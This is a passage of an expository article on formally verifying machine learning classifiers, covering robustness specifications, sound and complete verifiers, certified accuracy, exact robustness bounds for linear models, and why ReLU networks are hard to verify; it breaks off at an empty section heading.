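# Proving properties of machine learning models, and why the inputs must be constrained

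## Trained classifiers and what it means to prove something about one

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as required on every input in some set. Engineers have long applied it to hardware and hand-written software. More recently, researchers have applied it to machine learning models, which are functions that a computer fits to example data. Most of this work concerns neural networks, and much of it concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats or dogs, or files into harmless or malicious.

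People usually check a classifier by running it on a test set, a collection of labelled examples held back from training, and measuring its accuracy, the share it labels correctly. A proof covers far more inputs, usually infinitely many, including ones nobody has tried. But someone has to state exactly which inputs and which behaviour the proof is about, and a computer then has to find the proof.

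### The classifier as a fixed function

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and returns ten scores, one per digit. Training sets the numbers inside the classifier. They stay fixed afterwards, so the same input always gives the same scores. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a trained network as a pure function f, with no memory and no side effects.

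A neural network builds f out of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Such a function is called affine. Between the affine steps, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, most commonly the ReLU, max(0, z). The ReLU returns 0 for a negative number (it is off) and leaves a positive number unchanged (it is on). Without the nonlinear steps, the layers would reduce to a single affine function.

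Singh and colleagues use an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLUs and two classes:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
score of class 0 = a + b + 0.5
score of class 1 = 2a − b − 1

At the input (0.3, 0.4), a is 0.7 and b is 0. The scores are 1.2 and 0.4, so the prediction is class 0. The margin, which is the class 0 score minus the class 1 score, is 1.5 − a + 2b, and the classifier predicts class 0 wherever the margin is positive. The decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero. As x₁ increases, the boundary falls along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 to the point (0.75, 0.75), where the second ReLU becomes active, and then rises along the line x₂ = 0.5 + x₁/3.

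### Distance and adversarial examples

A norm measures how close two inputs are by the size of the change between them. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all the coordinates. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. The ball of radius r around a point c is the set of all inputs within distance r of c. In two dimensions, it is a diamond for L1, a disc for L2 and a square for L-infinity. For MNIST, the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 contains every image that differs from c by at most 0.1 in each pixel, even if all 784 pixels change.

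A point's robust radius, its distance to the decision boundary, depends on the norm. In the small network, the robust radius of (0.3, 0.4) is 0.4 in L-infinity, about 0.57 in L2 and 0.8 in L1. The point (0.7, 0.8) is a nearest boundary point under all three norms.

Interest in such distances comes largely from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One contains a small, precisely computed added pattern, and an image classifier labelled it a yield sign. The alteration must leave the true class unchanged, so painting a yield symbol on the sign would not count. For images, a small norm ball stands in for this condition, since people agree that everything in a small enough ball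 shows the same thing. In malware detection, the altered file must instead still run and still do its damage.

### The form of a provable claim

Almost every claim in this field has the form

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

The input region X and the set of allowed outputs Y together form the specification. Singh and colleagues call X the precondition and Y the postcondition, while *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) equivalently defines them as a pair of true-or-false conditions. A counterexample is an x in X for which f(x) falls outside Y, and a single one makes the claim false.

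The small network is simple enough to verify by hand. Let X be the L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 around (0.3, 0.4), so that x₁ runs from 0 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.7, and let Y be the set of outputs in which class 0 scores higher. The claim is that every input in X produces an output in Y. Throughout X, a is at most 1.3 and b is at least 0, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2, which proves the claim. The claim is false for radius 0.5, because X then includes the point (0.8, 0.9), where class 0 scores 2.2 and class 1 scores 2.4.

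*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains why we cannot prove that a classifier is right. Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a short routine computes the factorial of its input, which was possible because mathematics defines the factorial. No formula defines which arrays of pixels show a cat, which is why people train a network to recognize cats. We can instead try to prove narrower properties that a good classifier should have.

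Robustness around one image is the most studied of these properties. For a picture c that the network correctly classifies as a 7, X is the ball of all x with ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ 0.1, and Y is the set of all score lists in which the score for 7 is the largest. The property holds if the margin of the score for 7 over each of the nine other scores is positive everywhere in the ball.

A property can also limit the output of a controller. A prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It outputs scores for five advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks. In one of them, X contains every situation in which the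 intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. Y requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. Both angles can take any value, so X is a large block of flight situations that isn't centred on a particular example.

Katz and colleagues proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. They also tested a related property, that under the same conditions "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score of the five, and found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the specification was too strict. A counterexample shows that a network violates its specification, but an engineer still has to decide which of the two to change.

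Monotonicity requires that raising an input never lowers the output. For example, some databases use a network to estimate how many rows a query will return, and a broader query should not get a smaller estimate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verification tools, includes this case among the contest's problems. Formally, monotonicity means that f(x) ≤ f(x′) for all x and x′ in the region with x ≤ x′. This property compares two runs of the network, so it does not fit the general form directly. To make it fit, one can treat the pair (x, x′) as one longer input and f(x′) − f(x) as the output, and require that output to be at least 0. Where f has a derivative, one can instead prove that the derivative is never negative in the region, and Singh and colleagues develop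 methods for doing so. The contest's standard file format could not express several runs of one network until *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) extended it.

Singh and colleagues call a property local if its input region is the neighbourhood of a particular test example, and global if it refers to no example. Robustness around the picture c is therefore local, while the ACAS Xu limit is global, although its region is still bounded. Global properties give stronger assurance, but for images and text they are hard even to write down, since a single pixel value has no meaning on its own.

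Robustness also has a global version, which requires any two inputs that are close together, wherever they lie, to receive similar scores. Like monotonicity, this is a relation between runs, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) builds its method on that fact. Katz and colleagues encoded global robustness with two side-by-side copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and succeeded only on small networks. Progress has been slow since then. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) says that local tools can handle thousands of neurons and existing global verifiers only tens, and proposes a faster technique.

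### Testing and verification

Suppose a tester tries a million pictures from the ball around the handwritten 7, and the network classifies every one as a 7. Nearly all of the ball is still untested, because even if each pixel could take only three values, the ball would contain 3⁷⁸⁴ pictures, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros.

Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, draw the line as follows. Testing means running a system under various conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving a convincing reason to believe that it will behave properly across a wide variety of situations, including ones that nobody has tried. A tester who finds n inputs that cause failure may conclude that at least n such inputs exist. For security one needs a bound in the other direction, that at most n exist, and no amount of testing supplies it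 when the set is infinite. A proof over X does: within X the number of failures is zero. (Which inputs ought to be in X, the "legal" ones in Goodfellow and Papernot's phrase, is a separate matter.)

Stronger testing can only raise the lower bound. The fast gradient sign method, for example, is an attack that takes little computation. It approximates the model's error by a linear function and moves every pixel in the direction that increases it. A model that withstands this attack may still fail against a slower search by numerical optimisation. Goodfellow and Papernot conceded that testing on unusual inputs was enough to expose the flaws in the models of their day, because those models broke so easily. Proof becomes necessary once attacks begin to fail, because a tester then cannot tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

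### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes f, X and Y and reports that the property is proved, gives a counterexample, or reports that it could not decide. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) writes these results as 1, −1 and 0. Most verifiers work on the negated question. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes them as looking for an x in X that violates the property. If they can show that none exists, the property holds.

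A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "undecided" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may leave a true property undecided however long it runs, usually because it works with an approximation of the network that is quicker to compute. In practice, users set a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it also returns "undecided", as happened to Katz and colleagues on four of their networks.

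The contest's scoring reflects the weight the field puts on soundness. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns none, and a wrong result loses 150. In 2026 the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

Soundness in this sense is a property of the method as designed. The program that implements it can still have bugs, quite apart from the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result, or a missing counterexample, for eight of the thirteen tools. The leading tool had one. One newcomer had 955, and its author traced its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. Anybody can check a counterexample by feeding the input to the network and looking at the output, but an outsider can't check a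 bare answer of "proved" this way. For this reason, the contest includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report these properties as proved, and the organisers want verifiers eventually to print proofs that a separate program can check.

One entrant, SobolBox, shows how testing can be mistaken for verification. It spreads sample points over X, searches from those with the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The observed range is never wider than the true range but may be narrower, so a violation may lie in the part the search missed.

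### Statistical guarantees

Testing a classifier on randomly drawn inputs can give more assurance than a handful of tests, but less than a proof. If the classifier correctly handles 3,000 inputs drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs drawn the same way. The computation needed to establish this upper bound hardly depends on the size of the network. Two of the contest's tools, NNV and n2v, offer a more refined version of this method, which the NNV team recommends for networks and input regions that are too large for NNV's other techniques.

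A statistical guarantee differs from a proof over a set in two ways. It allows rare failures, and it holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot stress the second condition because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one input in a billion makes the classifier fail, random sampling will almost never find it, but an attacker who follows the gradient of the model's error may find it in seconds. A proof that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X involves no probabilities, and it holds even when an attacker chooses the input from X. However, it covers only inputs in X, whereas a statistical guarantee can cover the whole range of inputs that a system receives in ordinary use.

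### Certified accuracy

Local robustness concerns one image at a time, so researchers evaluate a whole classifier by attempting the proof for each image in a test set. They then report the certified accuracy at a stated radius, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

In an invented example with 100 images and a fixed radius, a network classifies 90 images correctly, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. Of those 90, the verifier proves 62 robust, finds counterexamples for 20 and leaves 8 undecided. The certified accuracy is therefore 62 per cent. The share that is both correct and robust lies between 62 and 70 per cent, depending on the 8 undecided images. A tester who used only attacks and found the same 20 failures would report 70 per cent, but could not tell whether any of the remaining 70 images was robust. The 10 misclassified images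 do not count towards certified accuracy, even if the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball around each of them. If they did, a classifier that returned the same class for every input would score 100 per cent.

Each of the 62 proofs is a deterministic statement about one ball. The 62 per cent figure is a statistic, so applying it to new images requires assuming that they resemble the test set.

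Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks were trained specifically to be provably robust, and the verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts, which is the most that a perfect verifier could have certified.

| L-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
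|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At radius 2/255, a change of two brightness levels out of 255, the wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrower one's. This does not show that the wider network is less robust, because the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its images. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent, a range that contains the narrower network's entire range. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, so a network that is harder to analyse can score lower without being less robust.

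Complexity theory bears on whether more computing time would settle the undecided images. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given specification is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be quickly translated into this one. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, which is an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

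## Why a linear classifier can be bounded exactly

Without its ReLUs, a network reduces to a single affine function, and a short calculation replaces the search that can take a verifier exponential time. Logistic regression and the perceptron, two of the oldest methods in machine learning, produce classifiers of this kind, known as linear classifiers. With two classes, such a classifier computes one score,

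s(x) = w·x + b.

Here w is a list of weights, one per input, b is a bias, and w·x means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where n is the number of inputs. The classifier predicts one class where the score is positive and the other where it is negative. Its decision boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general.

### The worst score in a ball

If the input moves from x to x + δ, the score changes by w·δ, whatever x was. To find the worst score in a ball of radius r, we therefore need only the most extreme value of w·δ among changes of size at most r. Hölder's inequality limits it:

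|w·δ| ≤ D × ‖δ‖, where D is the dual norm of w.

The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. For the L-infinity norm, each δᵢ lies between −r and r, so each product wᵢδᵢ is at least −r|wᵢ|. The sum is therefore at least −r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is −r times the L1 norm of w.

Suppose that x has a positive score. The lowest score in the ball is then exactly w·x + b − rD. In L-infinity, lowering every coordinate of x with a positive weight by r and raising every coordinate with a negative weight by r gives this score. In L2, the lowest-scoring input lies at distance r from x in the direction opposite to w. In L1, the whole change goes into the coordinate with the largest weight in absolute value. The possible score changes fill the whole interval from −rD to rD, as *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*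 (2026) notes for L2.

The prediction can change once the worst score reaches zero, so

robust radius = |w·x + b| / D.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves this formula for every p from 1 to infinity. For example, if w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the input x = (1, 0.5) has a score of 1.5.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Robust radius | Nearest boundary point |
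|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) |
| L2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0.67 | (0.4, 0.8) |
| L1 | 2 | 0.75 | (0.25, 0.5) |

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the L-infinity case as a cube that grows around x until one of its corners touches the boundary. In the example, the cube is a square, and its top left corner touches first.

A verifier built on this formula is sound and complete, and it never returns "undecided". Certified accuracy therefore equals true robust accuracy, without the range of uncertainty that timeouts leave for deep networks. The verifier computes D once for the whole classifier, then needs one score and one division for each new input.

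Changing the norm multiplies every robust radius of a given linear classifier by the same factor, as Risse and Göpfert's proof also shows, but it can change which of two classifiers is more robust at a given input. Suppose the first has weights (1, 1), the second has weights (1.6, 0), and both give an input a score of 1. In L-infinity, their radii are 0.5 and 0.625, so the second is more robust there. In L2, their radii are 0.71 and 0.625, so the first is more robust.

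### Several classes, boxes and polytopes

A linear classifier for ten digits has a list of weights and a bias for each digit. If it labels an image x as a 7, its margin over the digit 1 is (w₇ − w₁)·x + (b₇ − b₁), where w₇ and w₁ are now whole lists of weights. This margin is again an affine function of x, so the same formula applies, with the dual norm of w₇ − w₁ as D. The robust radius is the smallest of the nine distances, one for each rival digit. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) states this result. The nearest rival may not be the digit with the second-highest score, because the distance also depends on D. A margin of 0.5 with D = 2 gives a distance of 0.25, while a margin of 1 with D = 10 gives 0.1.

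The order of the subtraction and the norm matters. If the weights are (5, 1) for one class and (4, 2) for the other, their difference is (1, −1), which has an L1 norm of 2. Bounding the two scores separately means adding their L1 norms, 6 and 6, which gives a radius six times too small. That bound is still sound, but it doesn't account for how most changes raise or lower both scores together.

The bound is just as easy to compute when the inputs are constrained to a box, meaning each input xᵢ has its own lower and upper limit. The score is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit.

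Pixel values have a fixed range, so some points in a ball around an image may not be valid images. For w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 0.9), the formula gives an L-infinity radius of 1.1/3 ≈ 0.37, but the corresponding boundary point has a second coordinate of 1.27, which is outside the allowed range of 0 to 1. Within that range, the second coordinate can rise only by 0.1, so the first must fall by 0.5 to reach the boundary, and the true radius is 0.5.

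Hein and Andriushchenko give an algorithm for this combined problem. For the L-infinity norm, the algorithm moves all the coordinates at the same rate and stops each one at its limit. The score falls at a constant rate between stops, so the algorithm sorts the stopping points and finds the interval in which the score reaches zero. If the score never reaches zero, every input in the box has the same predicted class. The running time is proportional to n log n, where n is the number of coordinates. There are similar algorithms for L1 and L2.

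A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, which a list of linear inequalities describes. Finding the lowest score in a polytope is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve in polynomial time. The older polynomial-time algorithms need more arithmetic steps when the numbers have more digits. Removing this dependence was one of the two big open problems in optimization for which OpenAI has announced solutions, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

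Linear inequalities can express relations between inputs, which a box cannot. Let x₁ range from 0.2 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0 as before. The claim that the score is always positive is false, because (0.2, 1) scores −0.6. If we add the constraint x₂ ≤ x₁, the lowest score becomes 0.2, at (0.2, 0.2), and the claim is true. This follows from 2x₁ − x₂ = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂), where the first term is at least 0.2 and the second is at least 0. Linear programming always supplies a proof of this kind, a weighted sum of the constraints that anyone can check without trusting the solver.

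### Many small changes

An exact proof can establish very little robustness. Suppose a linear classifier for MNIST images gives each of the 784 pixels a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an image scores 0.5. The L1 norm of the weights is 7.84, so the L-infinity radius is 0.5/7.84 ≈ 0.064, or about 16 brightness levels out of 255. Changing one pixel by that amount moves the score by only 0.00064, but changing all 784 can move it by 0.5.

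*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument. If the weights have average size m, changing each of n inputs by ε can shift the score by εmn, so the shift grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. This explanation of adversarial examples applies even to linear models, whereas earlier ones relied on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

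If each pixel in the example instead moves up or down by 0.064 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.018, which is 1/28 of the change needed to reach the boundary. Random testing in a slightly larger ball would therefore almost certainly miss the failures that the formula proves exist.

A large number of inputs doesn't by itself make the radius small. If we split every pixel into four identical ones and divide its weight equally among them, n quadruples, but the score, the L1 norm of w and the L-infinity radius all stay the same. The radius shrinks when additional inputs increase the norm of w without a matching increase in the score. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) accordingly calls high dimension a potential cause of adversarial examples, and gives the condition for small L2 changes to alter the classification: |w·x| must be much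 smaller than the L2 norm of w.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7, and it misclassified 1.6 per cent of the images. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rose to 99 per cent, although people can still read digits altered this much. They chose the changes with the fast gradient sign method, which finds the exact worst case for a linear model but only approximates it for a deep network. The certified accuracy of their linear model at this radius is therefore 1 per cent.

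Whether a radius is large depends on the norm and the data. Risse and Göpfert measured distances between MNIST images of different digits, and the closest pairs were 0.88 apart in L-infinity, 3.03 in L2 and 19.16 in L1. The example's L-infinity radius of 0.064 is much smaller than 0.88, but its L1 radius is 0.5/0.01 = 50, which is larger than 19.16. Around some images, an L1 ball of that size contains a picture of another digit, so proving that the prediction never changes within the ball would prove that the classifier mislabels at least one of the two images.

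Because the worst score has a formula, training can use it directly. To train logistic regression against L-infinity changes of size ε, one subtracts ε times the L1 norm of w from the margin of every training example, without searching for altered images. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses training on this same formula. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the resulting problem is convex. Every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global one, so an algorithm can find the weights with the lowest worst-case training loss.

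Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear score has the same slope everywhere, so no choice of weights can keep it flat around each training example and still let it differ between examples. A network with a hidden layer can represent a function that does both, although ordinary training may not find it.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, an explanation that *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described as generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence against it. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed more linear regions (regions where the network is a single affine function) than a line in a random direction did. The many-dimensions argument, which is a theorem about linear models,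 is at best a partial explanation of why deep networks are vulnerable.

### Flipping yes-or-no features

Some classifiers take yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a particular word. The natural distance between two such inputs is the number of features in which they differ. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines the problem of deciding whether changing at most k features can flip the output. It proves that the problem takes polynomial time for perceptrons and is NP-complete for multilayer ReLU networks.

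Suppose a perceptron's current output is 1, which Barceló and colleagues define as a score of at least 0. They call the amount by which flipping a feature lowers the score the feature's importance. This is the feature's weight if it flips from 1 to 0, and minus its weight if it flips from 0 to 1. The algorithm sorts the features by importance, flips the k most important ones, leaving out any whose importance isn't positive, and checks the output. If the output hasn't changed, no other choice of k features can change it, because none lowers the score by more.

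Their example has weights (3, −5, −2) and the input (1, 0, 1), so the importances are 3, 5 and −2. With a bias of 5, the score is 6. Flipping the second feature lowers it to 1, and flipping the first as well lowers it to −2, so changing the output takes at least two flips. Hein and Andriushchenko's algorithm for L1 distance in a box works in much the same way, moving the inputs with the largest weights to their limits first.

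Sorting works because flipping a feature changes the score by a fixed amount, whichever other features are flipped. This is no longer true with even a single ReLU. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 at (0, 0) and stays 0 if only one feature flips, but becomes 1 if both do. In a large network, the effect of each flip can depend on many others, and Barceló and colleagues used such dependencies to encode an NP-complete problem about graphs.

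They compared the two kinds of model on other questions too:

| Question about an input with n yes-or-no features | Perceptron | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do the values of these chosen features guarantee the output? | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do some k features guarantee the output? | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
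| With some features fixed, how many inputs get output 1? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Checking whether the chosen features determine the output is a verification problem in which X contains every input that agrees with x on those features, and Y contains only the current output. For coNP-complete problems, a "no" answer can be checked quickly, in this case with a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder. All these results concern the worst case, so they don't show that a typical trained network is hard to analyse.

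### Where linearity stops helping

Counting is hard even for a perceptron, as the table's last row shows. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, and its complete problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. Barceló and colleagues start from the problem of counting the subsets of items that fit within a weight limit, which a perceptron can represent directly with one feature for each item. Verification only requires checking the worst input, because if that input doesn't violate the property, no input does. An exact count of violations also depends on how the weights combine in all the other inputs.

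Linearity still helps somewhat. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can go through the features one at a time and count the ways to reach each possible total. For 784 features with weights between −100 and 100, there are at most 156,801 totals, so the count takes about 123 million additions, whereas trying every input would mean checking 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. For larger weights, an efficient algorithm can approximate the count as closely as desired. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, neither shortcut extends to multilayer networks.

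Whole-number inputs can also make the worst score hard to find when a constraint links several inputs. If each input only has its own limits, the rule for boxes still applies. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ must each be 0 or 1, that 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, and that the score is 2.5 − 2x₁ − 2x₂. At most one feature can be 1, so the lowest score is 0.5. A linear program that allows fractions finds −0.5 instead, for example at (0.75, 0.75), which isn't a legal input. Linear programming is still sound, but it is no longer complete. With many features and one such constraint, finding the exact minimum is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

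Some questions are hard to answer for whole-number inputs even without a linking constraint. One is whether a feature is redundant, meaning that changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other features. In the score 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 0.5x₄ − 3, x₄ is redundant if every feature is 0 or 1, because the other terms add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, and adding 0.5 never changes the sign. If the features can take any value from 0 to 1, the other terms can add up to −0.25, and changing x₄ from 0 to 1 then changes the sign.

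Additive models apply a separate function to each input and add up the results. Linear models are the simplest case. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that testing whether a feature of an additive model is redundant is coNP-complete when the inputs are discrete. When the inputs are continuous and the functions are smooth, the test takes polynomial time, because a feature is redundant only if its term is always zero.

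A nonlinear step before the linear classifier causes a different problem. The formula gives the exact distance to the boundary in terms of the features this step produces, but a specification usually concerns the original inputs, so a proof must also bound how far the features can move when the input moves by r. *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit* (2022) studies linear classifiers whose features come from sparse coding, which represents a signal as a combination of a few basic patterns. Its guarantees require both the classifier's margin and a separate theorem on the stability of that representation.

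Hein and Andriushchenko extend the formula to smooth nonlinear classifiers by replacing D with the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient anywhere in the ball. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the result is exact. For a network with one hidden layer, they could compute only an upper bound on that norm, which gives a lower bound on the robust radius. They also derived a lower bound for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, but described it as "not very tight" because they had bounded each term of a long sum separately.

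A neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of inputs whose change can flip the output is NP-complete for these models when the inputs are continuous, but takes polynomial time when each input can take only a fixed, small number of values. In the second case, a program can run each small network on every permitted value, record its highest and lowest results, and sort the inputs by importance as it would for a perceptron.

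## Why a deep network's decision boundary is hard to bound

A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so dividing the score by the size of its slope gives the distance to the decision boundary. The slope of a ReLU network's score depends on which ReLUs are on, and this changes across the input space. A verifier may therefore have to consider many on/off patterns, and no known algorithm avoids exponential time on every network.

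### How ReLUs divide the input space

In the small network with a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the margin of class 0 is 1.5 − a + 2b. The two ReLUs switch along the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂, which divide the plane into four linear regions, and the margin is affine in each region. The last column gives the margin's lowest value in the part of each region that lies in the L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around (0.3, 0.4).

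| a | b | Margin | Piece of the decision boundary | Lowest margin in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1.5 + x₁ − 3x₂ | x₂ = 0.5 + x₁/3 | −0.1 |
| on | off | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 | −0.2 |
| off | on | 1.5 + 2x₁ − 2x₂ | none | 1.5 |
| off | off | 1.5 | none | 1.5 |

Each ReLU adds one linear inequality to the description of a region, so finding the lowest margin in that region is a linear program. Solving all four programs gives a lowest margin of −0.2 at (0.8, 0.9), the counterexample already given for this radius. The same method is sound and complete for any ReLU network, provided there is time to solve a linear program for every activation pattern.

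In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call these sets activation regions and prove that they are convex. They reserve "linear region" for the sometimes larger sets that form when neighbouring regions share an affine function.

A ReLU in the first hidden layer switches along a hyperplane. A ReLU in a later layer receives values whose slopes change at the earlier hyperplanes, so its switching surface bends there. For example, if we add a second layer containing max(0, a + b − 1) to the small network, this ReLU switches along x₁ + x₂ = 1 where only a is on, along x₁ = 0.5 where both are on, and along x₁ − x₂ = 1 where only b is on. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which three first-layer ReLUs cut the plane into seven regions. The switching line of a second-layer ReLU bends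 into a closed ring that crosses six of these regions and splits each in two, making 13 in total. A fourth straight line could cross at most four of the original regions, making at most 11.

Adding layers can multiply the number of linear pieces in the function a network computes. The function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it ten times takes ten layers of two ReLUs each and produces a zigzag with 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1. A classifier that compares the result with 0.5 has 1,024 boundary points. A network with one input and all 20 ReLUs in a single layer has at most 21 pieces. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) restates a general construction of this kind, which Montúfar and colleagues published in 2014. The construction has p^(n₀(L−1)) regions, where n₀ is the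 number of inputs, L − 1 is the number of hidden layers and p grows with the width of the layers.

A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews tighter limits that account for the many contradictory patterns. The limit is much lower for networks with few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) puts it on the order of n^(hd) for d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs.

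### Layers without ReLUs

Depth alone does not cause the difficulty. Without ReLUs, two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂ compute

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is one affine function. Repeating the step merges any number of layers. If we remove the ReLUs from the small network, its margin becomes 1.5 + x₁ − 3x₂ everywhere. At (0.3, 0.4) the margin is then 0.6, and dividing by the L1 norm of the weights, which is 4, gives an L-infinity radius of 0.15. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that for such networks all the verification problems in earlier complexity studies take polynomial time.

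Conversely, verification can be hard even for shallow networks. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that it is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The paper also shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. With ten ReLUs, a verifier needs at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs and affine layers the network has.

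### A network that counts satisfied clauses

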